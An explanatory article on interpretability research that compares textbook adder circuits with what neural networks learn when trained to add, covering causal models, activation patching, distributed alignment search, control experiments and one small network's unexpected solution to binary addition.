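# Recognising known arithmetic circuits inside trained neural networks

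## What is an arithmetic circuit, and what would it mean to find one in a neural network?

An arithmetic circuit is a fixed arrangement of simple operations that computes a function of numbers, such as their sum. Engineers have designed many of them, and every computer processor contains some. A neural network can also learn to add from examples, but then training determines the procedure, which is spread across thousands or billions of unlabelled numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what procedure those numbers implement. Addition is a good test case because people already know several good ways to add and can describe each one exactly.

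A trained network that adds correctly may be using a procedure that engineers already know. We can't tell from its answers alone, because all correct adders give the same answers. We also can't read the procedure directly from the network's internals, because they aren't divided into gates and wires.

### Inside a trained network

The smallest unit of a neural network is the neuron. It takes several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its inputs. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the network's error on examples. After training, the weights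 stay fixed, while the activations vary with the input.

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time, applying the same weights at each step and passing a vector of activations to the next. Any information about earlier items that affects later steps must be in that vector.

A transformer, the design behind today's language models, takes in a whole stretch of text at once. The text is split into tokens, which for a number may be single digits or short runs of digits. For each token position, the transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns weights to the positions it can read from and adds a weighted mixture of what it reads there to the residual stream. The MLP is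 a block of neurons that processes each position separately.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes networks as learning parameters that implement an algorithm, with different parts learning different steps. A learned circuit is a set of parts, and the connections between them, that together carry out one such computation. The parts need not be single neurons. Individual neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, so the useful unit may be a direction in activation space, meaning a particular weighted combination of many activations. Unlike a chip designer, anyone looking for an adder in a network therefore has to decide what the components are before asking how they connect.

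### Passing the carry along

The simplest designed adder is the half adder, which adds two bits *a* and *b*. Its sum bit is *a* XOR *b*, which is 1 when exactly one of the two is 1. Its carry is *a* AND *b*. Every position after the lowest has to deal with a third bit as well, the carry *c* from the position to its right, and for that engineers use a full adder:

sum = *a* XOR *b* XOR *c*

carry out = *ab* OR *c*(*a* XOR *b*)

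Here *ab* is short for *a* AND *b*. A carry goes out if both digits are 1, or if exactly one is 1 and a carry came in. The textbook chapter *Arithmetic Circuits* describes the same two outputs as parity and majority. The sum bit is 1 when an odd number of the three inputs are 1, and the carry is 1 when at least two are. Two half adders and an OR gate make a full adder.

Connect one full adder per position, each carry output feeding the next carry input, and you have a ripple-carry adder. It is the method that children learn at school, and it works in any base. In decimal, each position adds its two digits and the incoming carry, writes down the last digit of the total, and sends a 1 to the left if the total is 10 or more. Here it adds 2457 and 1568:

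| Position | Digits | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 + 8 | 0 | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| Tens | 5 + 6 | 1 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 4 + 5 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Thousands | 2 + 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The written digits, from the bottom up, are 4025.

This design is slow because the positions must finish in order, the tens before the hundreds and so on. Engineers measure this delay as depth, the largest number of components on any path from input to output. The depth of a ripple-carry adder grows in proportion to the length of the numbers.

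Lecture slides for the University of Washington's *CSE 311 Foundations of Computing I* (2011) start from a machine that receives one pair of bits at a time, lowest first, and stores only whether there is a carry. Chaining together one copy of the machine's logic per position also gives the ripple-carry adder. A recurrent network that reads digits from the units upward is similar, since it has a loop and a memory, and the task requires one bit of memory. Ripple-carry is therefore a sensible first guess for recurrent networks, but only a guess. A transformer has a fixed number of layers and no loop within a single pass. If each layer moved a carry along by one position, a long enough chain of carries would need more layers than the transformer has.

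### Finding the carries together

The carry-lookahead adder gets around the waiting by using what the two digits at a position already determine. If they add up to 10 or more, a carry goes out whatever comes in, and the position gets the label *generate*. If they add up to 8 or less, no carry can go out, and the label is *kill*. If they add up to exactly 9, a carry goes out only if one comes in, and the label is *propagate*. In binary the three cases are two 1s, two 0s, and one of each. Brent and Kung (1982), in *A Regular Layout for Parallel Adders*, write the carry out of position *i* as

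*c*ᵢ = *g*ᵢ OR (*p*ᵢ AND *c*ᵢ₋₁)

where *g* is *a* AND *b*, and *p* is *a* XOR *b*. This is the full adder's carry formula with names for its pieces. On its own it saves no time, because each carry still depends on the one before.

The saving comes from labelling whole blocks of positions. Take two neighbouring positions as one unit. The higher position's label stands for the pair unless it is *propagate*, in which case the lower position's label stands:

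| | Lower: kill | Lower: propagate | Lower: generate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Higher: kill** | kill | kill | kill |
| **Higher: propagate** | kill | propagate | generate |
| **Higher: generate** | generate | generate | generate |

The same rule then combines blocks with blocks. Ladner and Fischer's *Parallel Prefix Computation* (1980) gives probably the best explanation of why this works. Each label is a function from the incoming carry to the outgoing one. *Kill* always returns 0, *generate* always returns 1, and *propagate* returns whatever it received. Combining two labels means applying one function after the other. The method applies to any machine that has a fixed, finite memory and reads its input piece by piece. Ladner and Fischer use binary addition as their worked example.

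Applying functions in succession is associative: for labels *x*, *y* and *z* in a row, combining *x* with *y* and then with *z* gives the same result as combining *x* with the block *yz*. Brent and Kung prove this directly for their pairs of bits, whose combining rule is

(*g*, *p*) ∘ (*ĝ*, *p̂*) = (*g* OR (*p* AND *ĝ*), *p* AND *p̂*)

with the higher position on the left. So the designer may group a long row of labels in any way that is convenient, as long as they stay in order. The convenient way is to combine neighbours in pairs, all pairs at once, then combine the pairs, and so on. The blocks double in length each round. Sixteen positions take four rounds and 1,024 positions take ten, which is what it means for the number of steps to grow with the logarithm of the length.

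An adder needs the carry at every position, but a single tree of pairs gives only the last one. The Kogge–Stone adder, a standard design, solves this by computing a label for a separate block at each position, and these blocks grow with each round. In the first round, each position combines its label with that of its right-hand neighbour. In the next round, it combines the resulting block label with the one two places to the right, then four places, and so on until every block reaches down to the units.

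For 2457 + 1568, the digit sums from thousands to units are 3, 9, 11 and 15, so the labels are *kill*, *propagate*, *generate* and *generate*. In the first round, the hundreds position replaces its *propagate* with the *generate* of the tens, and the other labels stay the same. The second round extends the blocks down to the units but changes no labels, leaving *kill*, *generate*, *generate* and *generate*. No carry enters at the units, so each *generate* now means a carry of 1 and the *kill* means a carry of 0. Each position then adds the carry from its right to its digit sum and keeps the last digit: 3 + 1 gives 4, 9 + 1 gives 0, 11 + 1 gives 2, and 15 gives 5. The answer is 4025 again.

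Both adders computed the same carries, but in different ways. The lookahead adder used only the hundreds and tens digits to determine that those two positions together generate a carry, whether or not the units produce one. The ripple-carry adder never computes whether a group of positions generates a carry on its own.

Lookahead saves more time when the numbers are longer. Counting one unit of time per logical operation, Brent and Kung calculate that adding two 64-bit numbers takes 24 units with their parallel scheme and 127 with the serial one. For 8-bit numbers, the difference is only 12 units versus 15. A network trained on two- or three-digit sums may similarly gain little from lookahead.

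### Adding by remainders

A residue number system does away with carries between positions, because it does away with positions. It represents a number by its remainders on division by several fixed numbers, the moduli, which normally share no common factor. With moduli 3, 5 and 7 there are 105 possible combinations of remainders, and each belongs to exactly one number from 0 to 104. Each remainder can then be added separately:

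| | Remainder by 3 | Remainder by 5 | Remainder by 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 26 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Sum | 4 → 1 | 3 → 3 | 8 → 1 |

The number between 0 and 104 that leaves remainders 1, 3 and 1 when divided by 3, 5 and 7 is 43. We can calculate it from the numbers 70, 21 and 15. Dividing 70 by 3 leaves remainder 1, and dividing it by 5 or 7 leaves 0. Likewise, 21 leaves remainder 1 for 5 and 15 leaves remainder 1 for 7, and each leaves 0 for the other two divisors. Multiplying each number by the matching remainder and adding gives 1 × 70 + 3 × 21 + 1 × 15 = 148, and subtracting 105 gives 43. Sums of 105 or more wrap around, so 60 + 50 gives 5.

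Each column of the table is a case of modular addition, which keeps only the remainder, as a clock does with hours. The columns don't depend on each other, so a machine can work on all of them at once. Other operations are hard, such as comparing two numbers or converting back to ordinary digits. Abdelhamid and Koppula (2017), in *Applying the Residue Number System to Network Inference*, designed chip components for running neural networks on remainders. They used the moduli 127, 129, 255 and 257, and arranged the steps to find the largest output without converting back, because conversion takes so much computation.

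Abdelhamid and Koppula designed their hardware to run a network, so it isn't evidence of what a network learns, but it does show how one design can contain another. To add within each remainder, they used a lookahead circuit with generate and propagate signals. Someone examining the chip could correctly report a residue number system or a carry-lookahead adder, depending on how closely they looked.

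### Three strengths of match

Someone who says that a network "contains a ripple-carry adder" might mean that it gives the same outputs as the adder for the same inputs, that it also computes the same intermediate quantities in the same order, or that its wiring matches the adder's component for component. These claims need very different amounts of evidence.

Agreement on inputs and outputs is the weakest kind, because any two correct adders have it. In *Binary Adder Circuits of Asymptotically Minimum Depth, Linear Size, and Fan-Out Two*, Held and Spirkl (2015) review half a century of designs that compute the same carries in different ways. Sklansky's 1960 adder uses the fewest possible rounds of combining, but at 64 bits it sends one intermediate result to as many as 33 places. The Kogge–Stone adder takes the same number of rounds and sends each result to only two places, but it uses more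 components. Brent and Kung's adder uses far fewer components but takes about twice as many rounds. Ding, Ning and colleagues (2026), who trained a transformer to design adders of this family in *PrefixGPT*, note that the number of possible designs is exponentially large. A network with a perfect score on addition could be using any of them, or a design that no engineer has come up with.

A high score on random sums does not guarantee that the network computes addition. Two random decimal digits add up to 9 one time in ten, so three *propagate* labels in a row occur about once in a thousand. A network that worked out each carry from the three positions to the right, and assumed no carry when all three propagate, would get only about one digit in 2,000 wrong, but it would fail badly on 99999 + 1. An exercise in *Arithmetic Circuits* covers the binary version, where carries in sums of random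 bits almost never travel farther than a distance that grows with the logarithm of the length. Test sets therefore need long carry chains added deliberately.

Agreement on intermediate quantities, computed in the same order, is much more informative, and *match* on its own means this kind of agreement. A ripple-carry adder computes the carry into the tens, then uses it to get the carry into the hundreds, then uses that one for the thousands. A lookahead adder computes labels, then block labels, then carries. A residue adder computes remainders and no decimal carries. Finding one of these quantities in a network narrows the list of possible circuits but may not reduce it to one. For example, ripple-carry and lookahead adders both compute the carry into the hundreds, so if a network has a signal for that carry, telling the two apart requires knowing how the network computed it.

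We shouldn't expect a network to have the same wiring as a textbook circuit, since neurons are not logic gates. For example, two ReLU neurons are enough for a full adder. If the input bits are *a*, *b* and *c*, their total *t* = *a* + *b* + *c* is 0, 1, 2 or 3. Then ReLU(*t* − 1) − ReLU(*t* − 2) is 0, 0, 1 or 1 respectively, which is the carry, and *t* minus twice the carry is the sum bit. This adder has the same inputs and outputs as the textbook full adder but contains no XOR gate. A chain of these units matches a ripple-carry adder at the level of carries, although gate by gate the two would have almost nothing in common.

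The line between a circuit's quantities and its wiring depends on how detailed the description is. "Labels first, then carries" describes both Sklansky's adder and the Kogge–Stone adder, but a list of the blocks each one labels distinguishes them. A claim of a match is therefore incomplete without specifying which quantities it covers.

### Why start from circuits that people already know

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two ways of studying a network. Researchers can take it apart and then try to work out what each part does, or they can propose a set of concepts and look for components that correspond to them. Looking for a designed adder is an example of the second approach, and the concepts it uses are unusually precise.

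For any two numbers, a designed adder fixes the value of every internal quantity, including for inputs that no one has tried yet, whereas most proposals about what a network represents are vague in borderline cases. In 2457 + 1568, the hundreds digits add up to 9, so their label is *propagate*, which means that the carry from the tens passes on to the thousands. If the 4 is changed to a 3, the hundreds digits add up to 8, the label becomes *kill*, the carry into the thousands changes from 1 to 0, and the answer changes from 4025 to 3925. If a network has a ripple-carry or lookahead adder inside it, something in its activations should change when these values do. Researchers can look for that signal, or overwrite it and see whether the answer changes as it would in the designed adder.

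People who search for known circuits may find only what they already had in mind. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small transformer trained on modular addition, which a person might do with simple carries. The transformer had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, with numbers represented as points on circles, and researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect. A search limited to adders that pass carries would have found nothing, and it would have been wrong to conclude that the network had no orderly method.

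## How is a designed circuit compared with a trained network?

Engineers already have software that recognises adders in computer chips. Design tools turn a designer's request for an adder into a netlist, which is a list of logic gates and the wires between them. The tools also merge and rearrange gates to make the circuit smaller and faster, and the netlist has no labels showing which gates belong to which adder. Anyone checking the chip for mistakes or maliciously inserted circuitry has to find the adders again.

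### Recognising an adder in a chip

*GAMORA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method for finding full adders in a netlist. The software rewrites the netlist using only two-input AND gates and inverters. For each gate, it looks for a small set of earlier signals that determine the gate's output, and works out the truth table. A full adder outputs the parity and the majority of its three inputs, so the software looks for a parity output and a majority output that depend on the same three signals.

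This search is slow on big circuits, so Wu and colleagues trained a graph neural network, which operates on nodes and their connections, to label the gates instead. They trained it on small multipliers, which consist largely of adders, and tested it on much larger ones. It labelled almost 100% of the gates correctly in a simple type of multiplier and over 97% in a more complicated type, and it ran up to a million times faster than the exact search. Accuracy stayed above 92% after design tools rebuilt the circuits from the parts available in a particular manufacturing process.

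Adders are easier to find in some chips than in others. The programmable chip in *Stealing Maggie's Secrets* (2023) had special gates for carries, and the researchers found its adders by scanning for chains of these gates.

Working out which kind of adder a chip contains is harder. In *ReVEAL*, Chen, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained a network to identify the final adder in a multiplier from nine designs, including ripple-carry, carry-lookahead, Brent–Kung and Kogge–Stone. Its first guess was right 85% of the time, and the right design was among its top three guesses 98% of the time. Their software then tries to prove that the chip is equivalent to a template of the guessed design. A successful proof shows that the chip multiplies correctly, but it covers only inputs and outputs, so a template with the wrong adder can pass and the evidence for the design is still the network's guess.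 In one test, the software took 3.0 seconds to check a Brent–Kung multiplier against the correct template and 3.4 seconds against a ripple-carry one.

None of this software works directly on a trained network. A truth table needs a handful of inputs that are each 0 or 1, whereas a neuron may have hundreds of inputs that can be any number. A chip has a wire for each carry, but a network can spread a carry over many neurons that also encode other things. A network also computes only approximately, so its carry signal might be 0.93 for one sum and 1.08 for another, as long as the correct digit gets the highest score. Researchers therefore have to experiment on the network, and they first need to state precisely what the designed circuit predicts.

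### Writing the circuit as a causal model

A causal model is a list of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, argue that any precise claim that a system implements a computation has to start from one. A logic circuit converts easily, with a variable for each signal and a rule for each gate. We can also leave out the gates and keep only the larger steps. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, has a causal model of this kind for adding two-digit numbers. With a rule added for the last digit, it is:

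carry = 1 if the units digits total 10 or more, and 0 otherwise

units digit of the answer = last digit of the units total

remaining digits of the answer = first tens digit + second tens digit + carry

We can intervene on this model by replacing a variable's value with one we choose and recomputing everything that depends on it. For 27 + 15, the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. If we set the carry to 0, the answer becomes 32.

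Two adders that produce the same sum for every input can produce different answers when we intervene on an intermediate value. Take 57 + 48 = 105, where the units carry 1 into the tens, and the tens carry 1 into the hundreds. Suppose we change the carry into the tens to 0 after the adder has computed it. In a ripple-carry adder, the tens now total 9, so there is no carry into the hundreds and the answer is 95. A lookahead adder computes the carry into the hundreds from its *generate* and *propagate* labels, not from the finished carry into the tens, so only the tens digit changes and the answer is 195.

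The causal model is only a hypothesis. *MIB* itself notes that the language models in the benchmark may have no carry variable at all.

### Looking for the carry

Mistakes, when a network makes any, are the easiest evidence to collect because they require no access to its internals. A network that answers 32 to 27 + 15 has probably dropped a carry. The length of the carry chains on which a network fails can also help distinguish between circuits. In three steps, a ripple-carry adder can pass a carry along three positions, while a lookahead adder can combine labels across eight. A network that fails beyond three positions looks more like a ripple-carry adder, but it could also be a lookahead adder that saw too few long chains in training, so mistakes narrow the possibilities without establishing which circuit the network uses.

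The next step is to look for the carry inside the network. It could be at any token position and in any layer, along any of many directions. A common way to find candidates is to train a probe, a simple model that predicts the carry from the activations. Most probes are linear, meaning they compute a weighted sum of the activations and check whether it exceeds a threshold.

A successful probe shows that the carry can be decoded, but the network may not have computed it. If both units digits are still readable at that position, a linear probe can add them and check whether the total is at least 10, so it would find a "carry" even in a network that had only copied the digits. A carry that the network did compute may still have no effect on the answer. In *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, Lu, Schmidt and Zhao studied a transformer that adds 1 to binary numbers. Their probes read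 each intermediate quantity with at least 97% accuracy, but swapping activations along the probes' directions produced the predicted output only 68–82% of the time, where chance was 50%.

Ablation tests whether a component matters by removing its contribution. Zero ablation replaces its output with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over many inputs. If a network without a certain attention head fails only on sums with carries, the head probably has something to do with carries, but many kinds of damage can cause a failure. Zero may be a value that the component never normally produces, which *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for this kind of work, lists as a built-in limitation of zero ablation. The mean is usually less extreme, but it can be just as unnatural. Of the 100 possible pairs of units digits, 45 produce a carry, so the average carry is 0.45, although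 an actual carry is always 0 or 1. If ablation does no damage, the component may still be in use, because another one may supply the same information.

Activation patching replaces a component's activations with those from a run on another input. Researchers run the network on a clean input, which produces the behaviour they want to explain, and on a corrupted input, which does not. They can then copy activations in either direction, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains why the direction matters. Copying from the corrupted run into the clean one, called noising, tests whether the clean activations are necessary for the behaviour. Copying from the clean run into the corrupted one, called denoising, tests whether they are enough to restore it.

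Noising and denoising can disagree. In 57 + 48, the carry into the hundreds needs both a tens total of 9 and a carry from the units. In the corrupted input, 51 + 32, the tens total 8 and the units don't carry. Noising either quantity removes the carry into the hundreds, so both are necessary. Denoising either one alone doesn't restore it, because 9 + 0 and 8 + 1 both fall short of 10. A researcher who used only denoising, one quantity at a time, would wrongly conclude that neither was involved.

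When denoising succeeds, the patch identifies one way to control the behaviour, but other parts of the network might control it equally well (*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, 2026).

### Swapping one carry for another

An interchange intervention is activation patching in which the result is compared with a causal model's prediction. The base is the sum the network is computing, and the source is the sum that supplies the replacement activations.

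Let the base be 27 + 15 and the source 31 + 44. In the base, the units total 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. In the source, the units total 5, so the carry is 0 and the answer is 75. We run the network on both and save the source's activations where we think the carry is represented. Then we run the base again, overwriting its activations there with the saved ones. If this replaces only the carry, the tens come to 2 + 1 + 0 = 3, the units digit is still 2, and the network should output 32.

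Neither sum has 32 as its answer. The network would not give it if it ignored the swap, or if we had accidentally copied over the source's whole answer. Other results are informative too:

| Answer after the swap | What the replaced activations seem to hold |
|---|---|
| 42 | Nothing that affects the answer |
| 32 | The carry |
| 45 | The units digit of the answer |
| 35 | The total of the units digits, which determines both the carry and the units digit |
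| 82 | The total of the tens digits before the carry |
| 75 | The whole answer |

Some pairs of sums are much less useful. In one example from *MIB*, the base is 17 + 75 = 92 and the source is 11 + 71 = 82. The tens digits match, so the swap is less likely to disturb anything besides the carry. But replacing the carry gives 82, which is also the source's answer, so a swap that copied everything from the source would pass. *MIB* uses random pairs for the other half of its tests, and most of those don't have this problem.

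A single correct answer could be luck, so researchers repeat the test on many pairs. They also need to swap in both directions. With 31 + 44 as the base and 27 + 15 as the source, the predicted answer is 85.

Geiger, Harding and Icard list three conditions for saying that part of a system represents something. The part must carry information about the thing, the system must use that information, and it must be possible for the representation to be wrong. A probe can establish the first condition and an interchange intervention the second. For the third, researchers can examine the network's mistakes. If the network answers 32 to 27 + 15 with no intervention, and the supposed carry signal is 0 on that input, the signal is wrong in a way that explains the error.

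### Finding the right directions

These experiments require researchers to know which activations to swap. If they choose badly, they may miss a circuit that is there. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a network small enough to work through by hand. It computes *x*₁ AND *x*₂ using two hidden neurons:

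*h*₁ = *x*₁ cos 20° − *x*₂ sin 20°

*h*₂ = *x*₁ sin 20° + *x*₂ cos 20°

The network outputs *true* if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is more than 1.8. For inputs 0 and 1, *h*₁ and *h*₂ are −0.34 and 0.94, which total 0.60, so the output is *false*. For inputs 1 and 1, they are 0.60 and 1.28, which total 1.88, so the output is *true*.

The network's weights only rotate the two inputs by 20°, so each neuron holds a mixture of both inputs. If the first neuron held just the first input, copying its value from the second run into the first would have the same effect as changing the 0 to a 1, and the output would become *true*. Instead, the total becomes 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the output is still *false*, so the network doesn't match the AND circuit neuron by neuron. If we rotate the neurons' values back, we get two coordinates that equal the inputs exactly. Copying the first coordinate from the second run into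 the first then gives *true*, as predicted.

Nobody knows the right rotation for a trained network in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, uses training to find it. Each swap follows the formula

*h*′ = *h*_base + *R*(*R*ᵀ*h*_source − *R*ᵀ*h*_base)

*h*_base and *h*_source are the activations from the two runs at the same place in the network. The columns of *R* are a few perpendicular directions of length 1, and *R*ᵀ*h* measures how far *h* extends along each of them. The formula replaces the base's values along those directions with the source's and leaves everything perpendicular to them unchanged.

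As an example, let *h*_base be (3, 1), let *h*_source be (1, 5), and let *R* be the single direction (0.6, 0.8). The component along *R* is 2.6 for the base and 4.6 for the source. The difference is 2, so *h*′ is (3, 1) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 2.6). This new vector has the source's component along *R* and the base's component at right angles to *R*.

To train *R*, the researchers start with arbitrary directions and a large set of base–source pairs. The causal model supplies the correct answer for each swap. The training program makes the swap, compares the network's output with that answer, and adjusts *R* to reduce the error. The network's weights stay fixed, so DAS only looks for the directions that best fit the hypothesis.

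In the original version, researchers choose the layer and the number of directions themselves, usually by trying several. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that also learns the number of directions.

DAS considers only directions in activation space. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable in a pretrained language model that required anything more complicated. However, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial gains for methods with nonlinear components in a competition based on *MIB*. These gains are hard to interpret because a flexible enough nonlinear map could do the arithmetic itself, a problem that *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) examines.

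### What the score means

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the answer the causal model predicts. An IIA of 1 means every prediction tested was correct.

If the output is a single bit, random guessing gives an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 0.5. Whole sums are almost impossible to guess, but a swap that has no effect on the network can still score about 0.5 if the network adds correctly. This is because two random sums have the same units carry about half the time (0.45² + 0.55² ≈ 0.505), and in those cases the causal model predicts that swapping the carry changes nothing. The same swap would score 0 if the researchers used only pairs with different carries, so a reported IIA means little unless we know how they chose the pairs.

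Like accuracy, IIA measured on random sums can be high even if the network fails on every long carry chain, so researchers need to score those cases separately.

### Tests that predict no change

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests a hypothesis about a network by replacing activations that, if the hypothesis is true, can change without affecting the network's behaviour. Suppose the hypothesis is that a certain place in the network holds the units carry and nothing else that affects the answer. Then, while the network is adding 27 and 15, we should be able to replace the activations there with those from 38 + 46 and still get 42, because both sums have a units carry of 1. Causal scrubbing makes replacements of this kind throughout the network and measures how well it still performs.

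Causal scrubbing can catch a mistake that an interchange intervention might miss. If the place thought to hold the carry also held information about the tens digits, replacing its activations with those from another sum would often make the answer wrong, even when the carries agreed. Its weakness is that vague hypotheses pass easily. If someone claims only that the whole network uses all the digits to compute the sum, no activations can be replaced, so the claim can't fail. A good result therefore counts for more if the hypothesis allowed many replacements.

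### Reading the weights

All these experiments use a sample of inputs, whereas the weights determine what the network does on every input, so in principle reading the weights gives the most complete evidence. Geiger, Harding and Icard built a small network by hand to show how a circuit can appear in the weights. Its task begins with checking whether two bits are the same, and two of its neurons compute ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁). Both neurons are 0 if the bits match, and exactly one is 1 if they don't. We can see this from the weights without running the network.

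Trained networks are rarely as neat as designed circuits. A weight measures how strongly one neuron affects another, but if each neuron encodes parts of several quantities, we need to know which combinations of neurons are meaningful before we can interpret the weights. Researchers can sometimes work this out in full for very small networks. In larger ones, they generally use experiments to find the important combinations, then check whether the weights connect them as the hypothesis requires.

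### Controls

DAS searches for the directions that give the highest score, so part of any score may come from the search itself. Running the same search on an untrained network can show how much. Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried this on randomly weighted networks that performed at chance. When the hidden layers were small, IIA also stayed at chance. When the hidden layers were orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, IIA rose because DAS had so much random structure to choose from. The untrained network should therefore be the same size as the trained one, and the pairs used for scoring should differ from those used to train *R*. Geiger, Wu and colleagues scored their main results on the training pairs and reported the best of three runs, so those scores may be somewhat too high.

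Another control is to test a wrong circuit, and the most informative ones give the right answers but compute them differently. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a network to look at two pairs of objects and decide whether both pairs contained matching objects or neither did. The obvious method is to check each pair and then compare the results. A rival method, which is also always correct, stores the identity of the first object and leaves the rest of the computation until the end. In the network's first layer, the obvious method reached an IIA of 1.00 and the rival only 0.52. The same search procedure produced both scores, so it can't explain the difference. When Geiger, Wu and colleagues swapped whole neurons instead of directions, even the obvious method scored no higher than 0.73.

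For an adder, a wrong circuit might carry when the digits total 9 or more instead of 10 or more. Changing one rule at a time is best, because the score should then fall only for the variables that rule affects.

A high score for the right circuit can still be misleading. Geiger, Wu and colleagues also tested a language model on whether one sentence implied another, when the two sentences differed by only one word. They found directions that seemed to encode whether the first word implied the second, as *dog* implies *mammal*, with an IIA of 1.00. But they could split those directions almost perfectly into one part for each word. The model had stored the two words there and had not yet computed the relation between them. Similarly, directions that seem to hold a carry might instead hold the two units digits, which a later layer adds. The answer 32 in the earlier example would not rule this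 out if the network computed the answer's units digit elsewhere.

The last control is to repeat the experiment with the same number of randomly chosen components. If patching twelve attention heads restores the right answer, researchers should check how often patching twelve random heads does too. This matters because patching enough of any network will restore its behaviour, and ablating enough will destroy it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends a similar check, which is to patch unrelated activations and confirm that nothing happens. For DAS, the equivalent is to swap activations along the same number of random directions.

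Even if the chosen components do better than random ones, some of them may be unnecessary. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tests for this in circuits that other researchers had found in language models. In two of them, removing 20% of the connections made little difference to how closely the circuit reproduced the full model's behaviour.

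## Do small networks trained to add learn a textbook adder?

Some do, but at least one does not. Between 2015 and 2024, researchers and hobbyists analysed several small networks trained only to add. The recurrent networks that added correctly stored a carry, as a ripple-carry adder does. A network that received all the bits at once had no chain of carries, although the person who trained it had expected one.

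### A wrong guess about logic gates

In *Logic Through the Lens of Neural Networks*, Casey Primozic describes training small networks to add two 8-bit numbers. The inputs were the sixteen bits, each coded as 1 or −1, and the outputs were the eight bits of the sum. Sums of 256 or more wrapped around, so 255 + 1 gave 0. In a 2023 post, *Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition*, he recalls expecting the neurons to act as logic gates, connected like a binary adder. He also thought the network might need eight layers, because in 11111111 + 00000001 the carry has to cross every position.

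His first network had five layers and learned the task easily. He then removed layers and neurons to make it easier to read. Training still found perfect solutions, though less often, with three layers of 12, 10 and 8 neurons. That network has only 422 weights and constants.

The first layer used an activation function that Primozic designed himself. Most networks use functions such as ReLU or tanh, and a single neuron with either function cannot compute XOR. Tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises once from −1 to 1, whereas Primozic's function changes direction twice. In its simplest form, it is −1 for totals of −3 or less, rises to 1 at −1, falls to −1 at 1, and rises again to 1 at 3, where it levels off. The other two layers used tanh.

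Many of the trained weights were close to round numbers such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Primozic rounded these from time to time during training and let the other weights adjust, until he could see a pattern. Within a first-layer neuron, the weights doubled from one bit to the next, and corresponding bits of the two numbers had matching weights. The weighted sum is therefore *a* + *b*, apart from a scale factor and a constant. A digital-to-analogue converter, which turns bits into a voltage, similarly uses resistors whose values double from bit to bit.

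The activation function recovers the bits from the total. As a number counts up from 0, its lowest bit goes 0, 1, 0, 1 and the next goes 0, 0, 1, 1. Bit *k*, where the lowest bit is bit 0, is 0 for 2ᵏ values and then 1 for the next 2ᵏ, so it is a square wave with a period of 2ᵏ⁺¹. A wave-shaped function with the right spacing is positive where the bit is 1 and negative where it is 0.

Three neurons with Primozic's function are enough to do this for 3-bit numbers. Each neuron uses the same weights for both numbers:

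| Neuron | Weights, lowest bit first | Constant | 3 + 4: total → output | 3 + 5: total → output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit 0 | 1, 0, 0 | −1 | −1 → 1 | 1 → −1 |
| Bit 1 | 0.5, 1, 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 → 0.5 | 0.5 → −0.5 |
| Bit 2 | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | −0.25 | −0.25 → 0.25 | 0.25 → −0.25 |

In binary, 3 is 011 and 4 is 100. They differ in every bit, so the inputs cancel and each total is just the constant. All three outputs are positive, which gives 111, or 7. For 3 + 5, or 011 + 101, both lowest bits are 1, so each total goes up by twice the lowest bit's weight. All three outputs become negative, which gives 000, the correct answer when 8 wraps around to 0.

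Each neuron here computes its own bit without needing another neuron's output, whereas a ripple-carry adder would have to pass a carry through every position to get from 111 to 000. The total in the bit 2 neuron is always (*a* + *b*)/2 − 3.75, so it crosses −2, 0 and 2 exactly where bit 2 changes, as the sum passes from 3 to 4, 7 to 8 and 11 to 12.

Primozic found that the later layers mostly combined the first layer's outputs and pushed them towards 1 or −1. For example, an output of 0.25 has the right sign but is far from 1, and multiplying it by 8 and applying tanh gives 0.96.

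He also retrained the network with a sine in place of his own function. The solution was much the same, except that the weights were fractions of π. This supports his explanation, because a sine changes sign every π, so the weights have to be scaled to match.

The weights he published are less tidy than the explanation. One neuron has the weights and constant in the last row of the table, but it also has weights of about 1 and −1 for the two numbers' fourth bits. These extra weights cancel if the fourth bits are equal, but if the bits differ, the neuron no longer gives bit 2 and other neurons have to correct for this.

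Another neuron is very close to an XOR gate for the lowest bits of the two numbers. Its main weights, which apply to those bits, are 1 and −1.04, and its constant is 1.05. If the bits are equal, the total is about 1 and the output is close to −1. If they differ, the total is about 3 or −1 and the output is close to 1. Primozic's original guess was therefore right for the lowest bit, the only one that never needs a carry.

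Primozic's evidence comes from reading weights and plotting activations. He didn't overwrite any activations to see whether the answer changed as his explanation predicts. The rounding also probably made the network tidier than ordinary training would have. He reports that similar patterns appeared in the first layer every time he trained the network.

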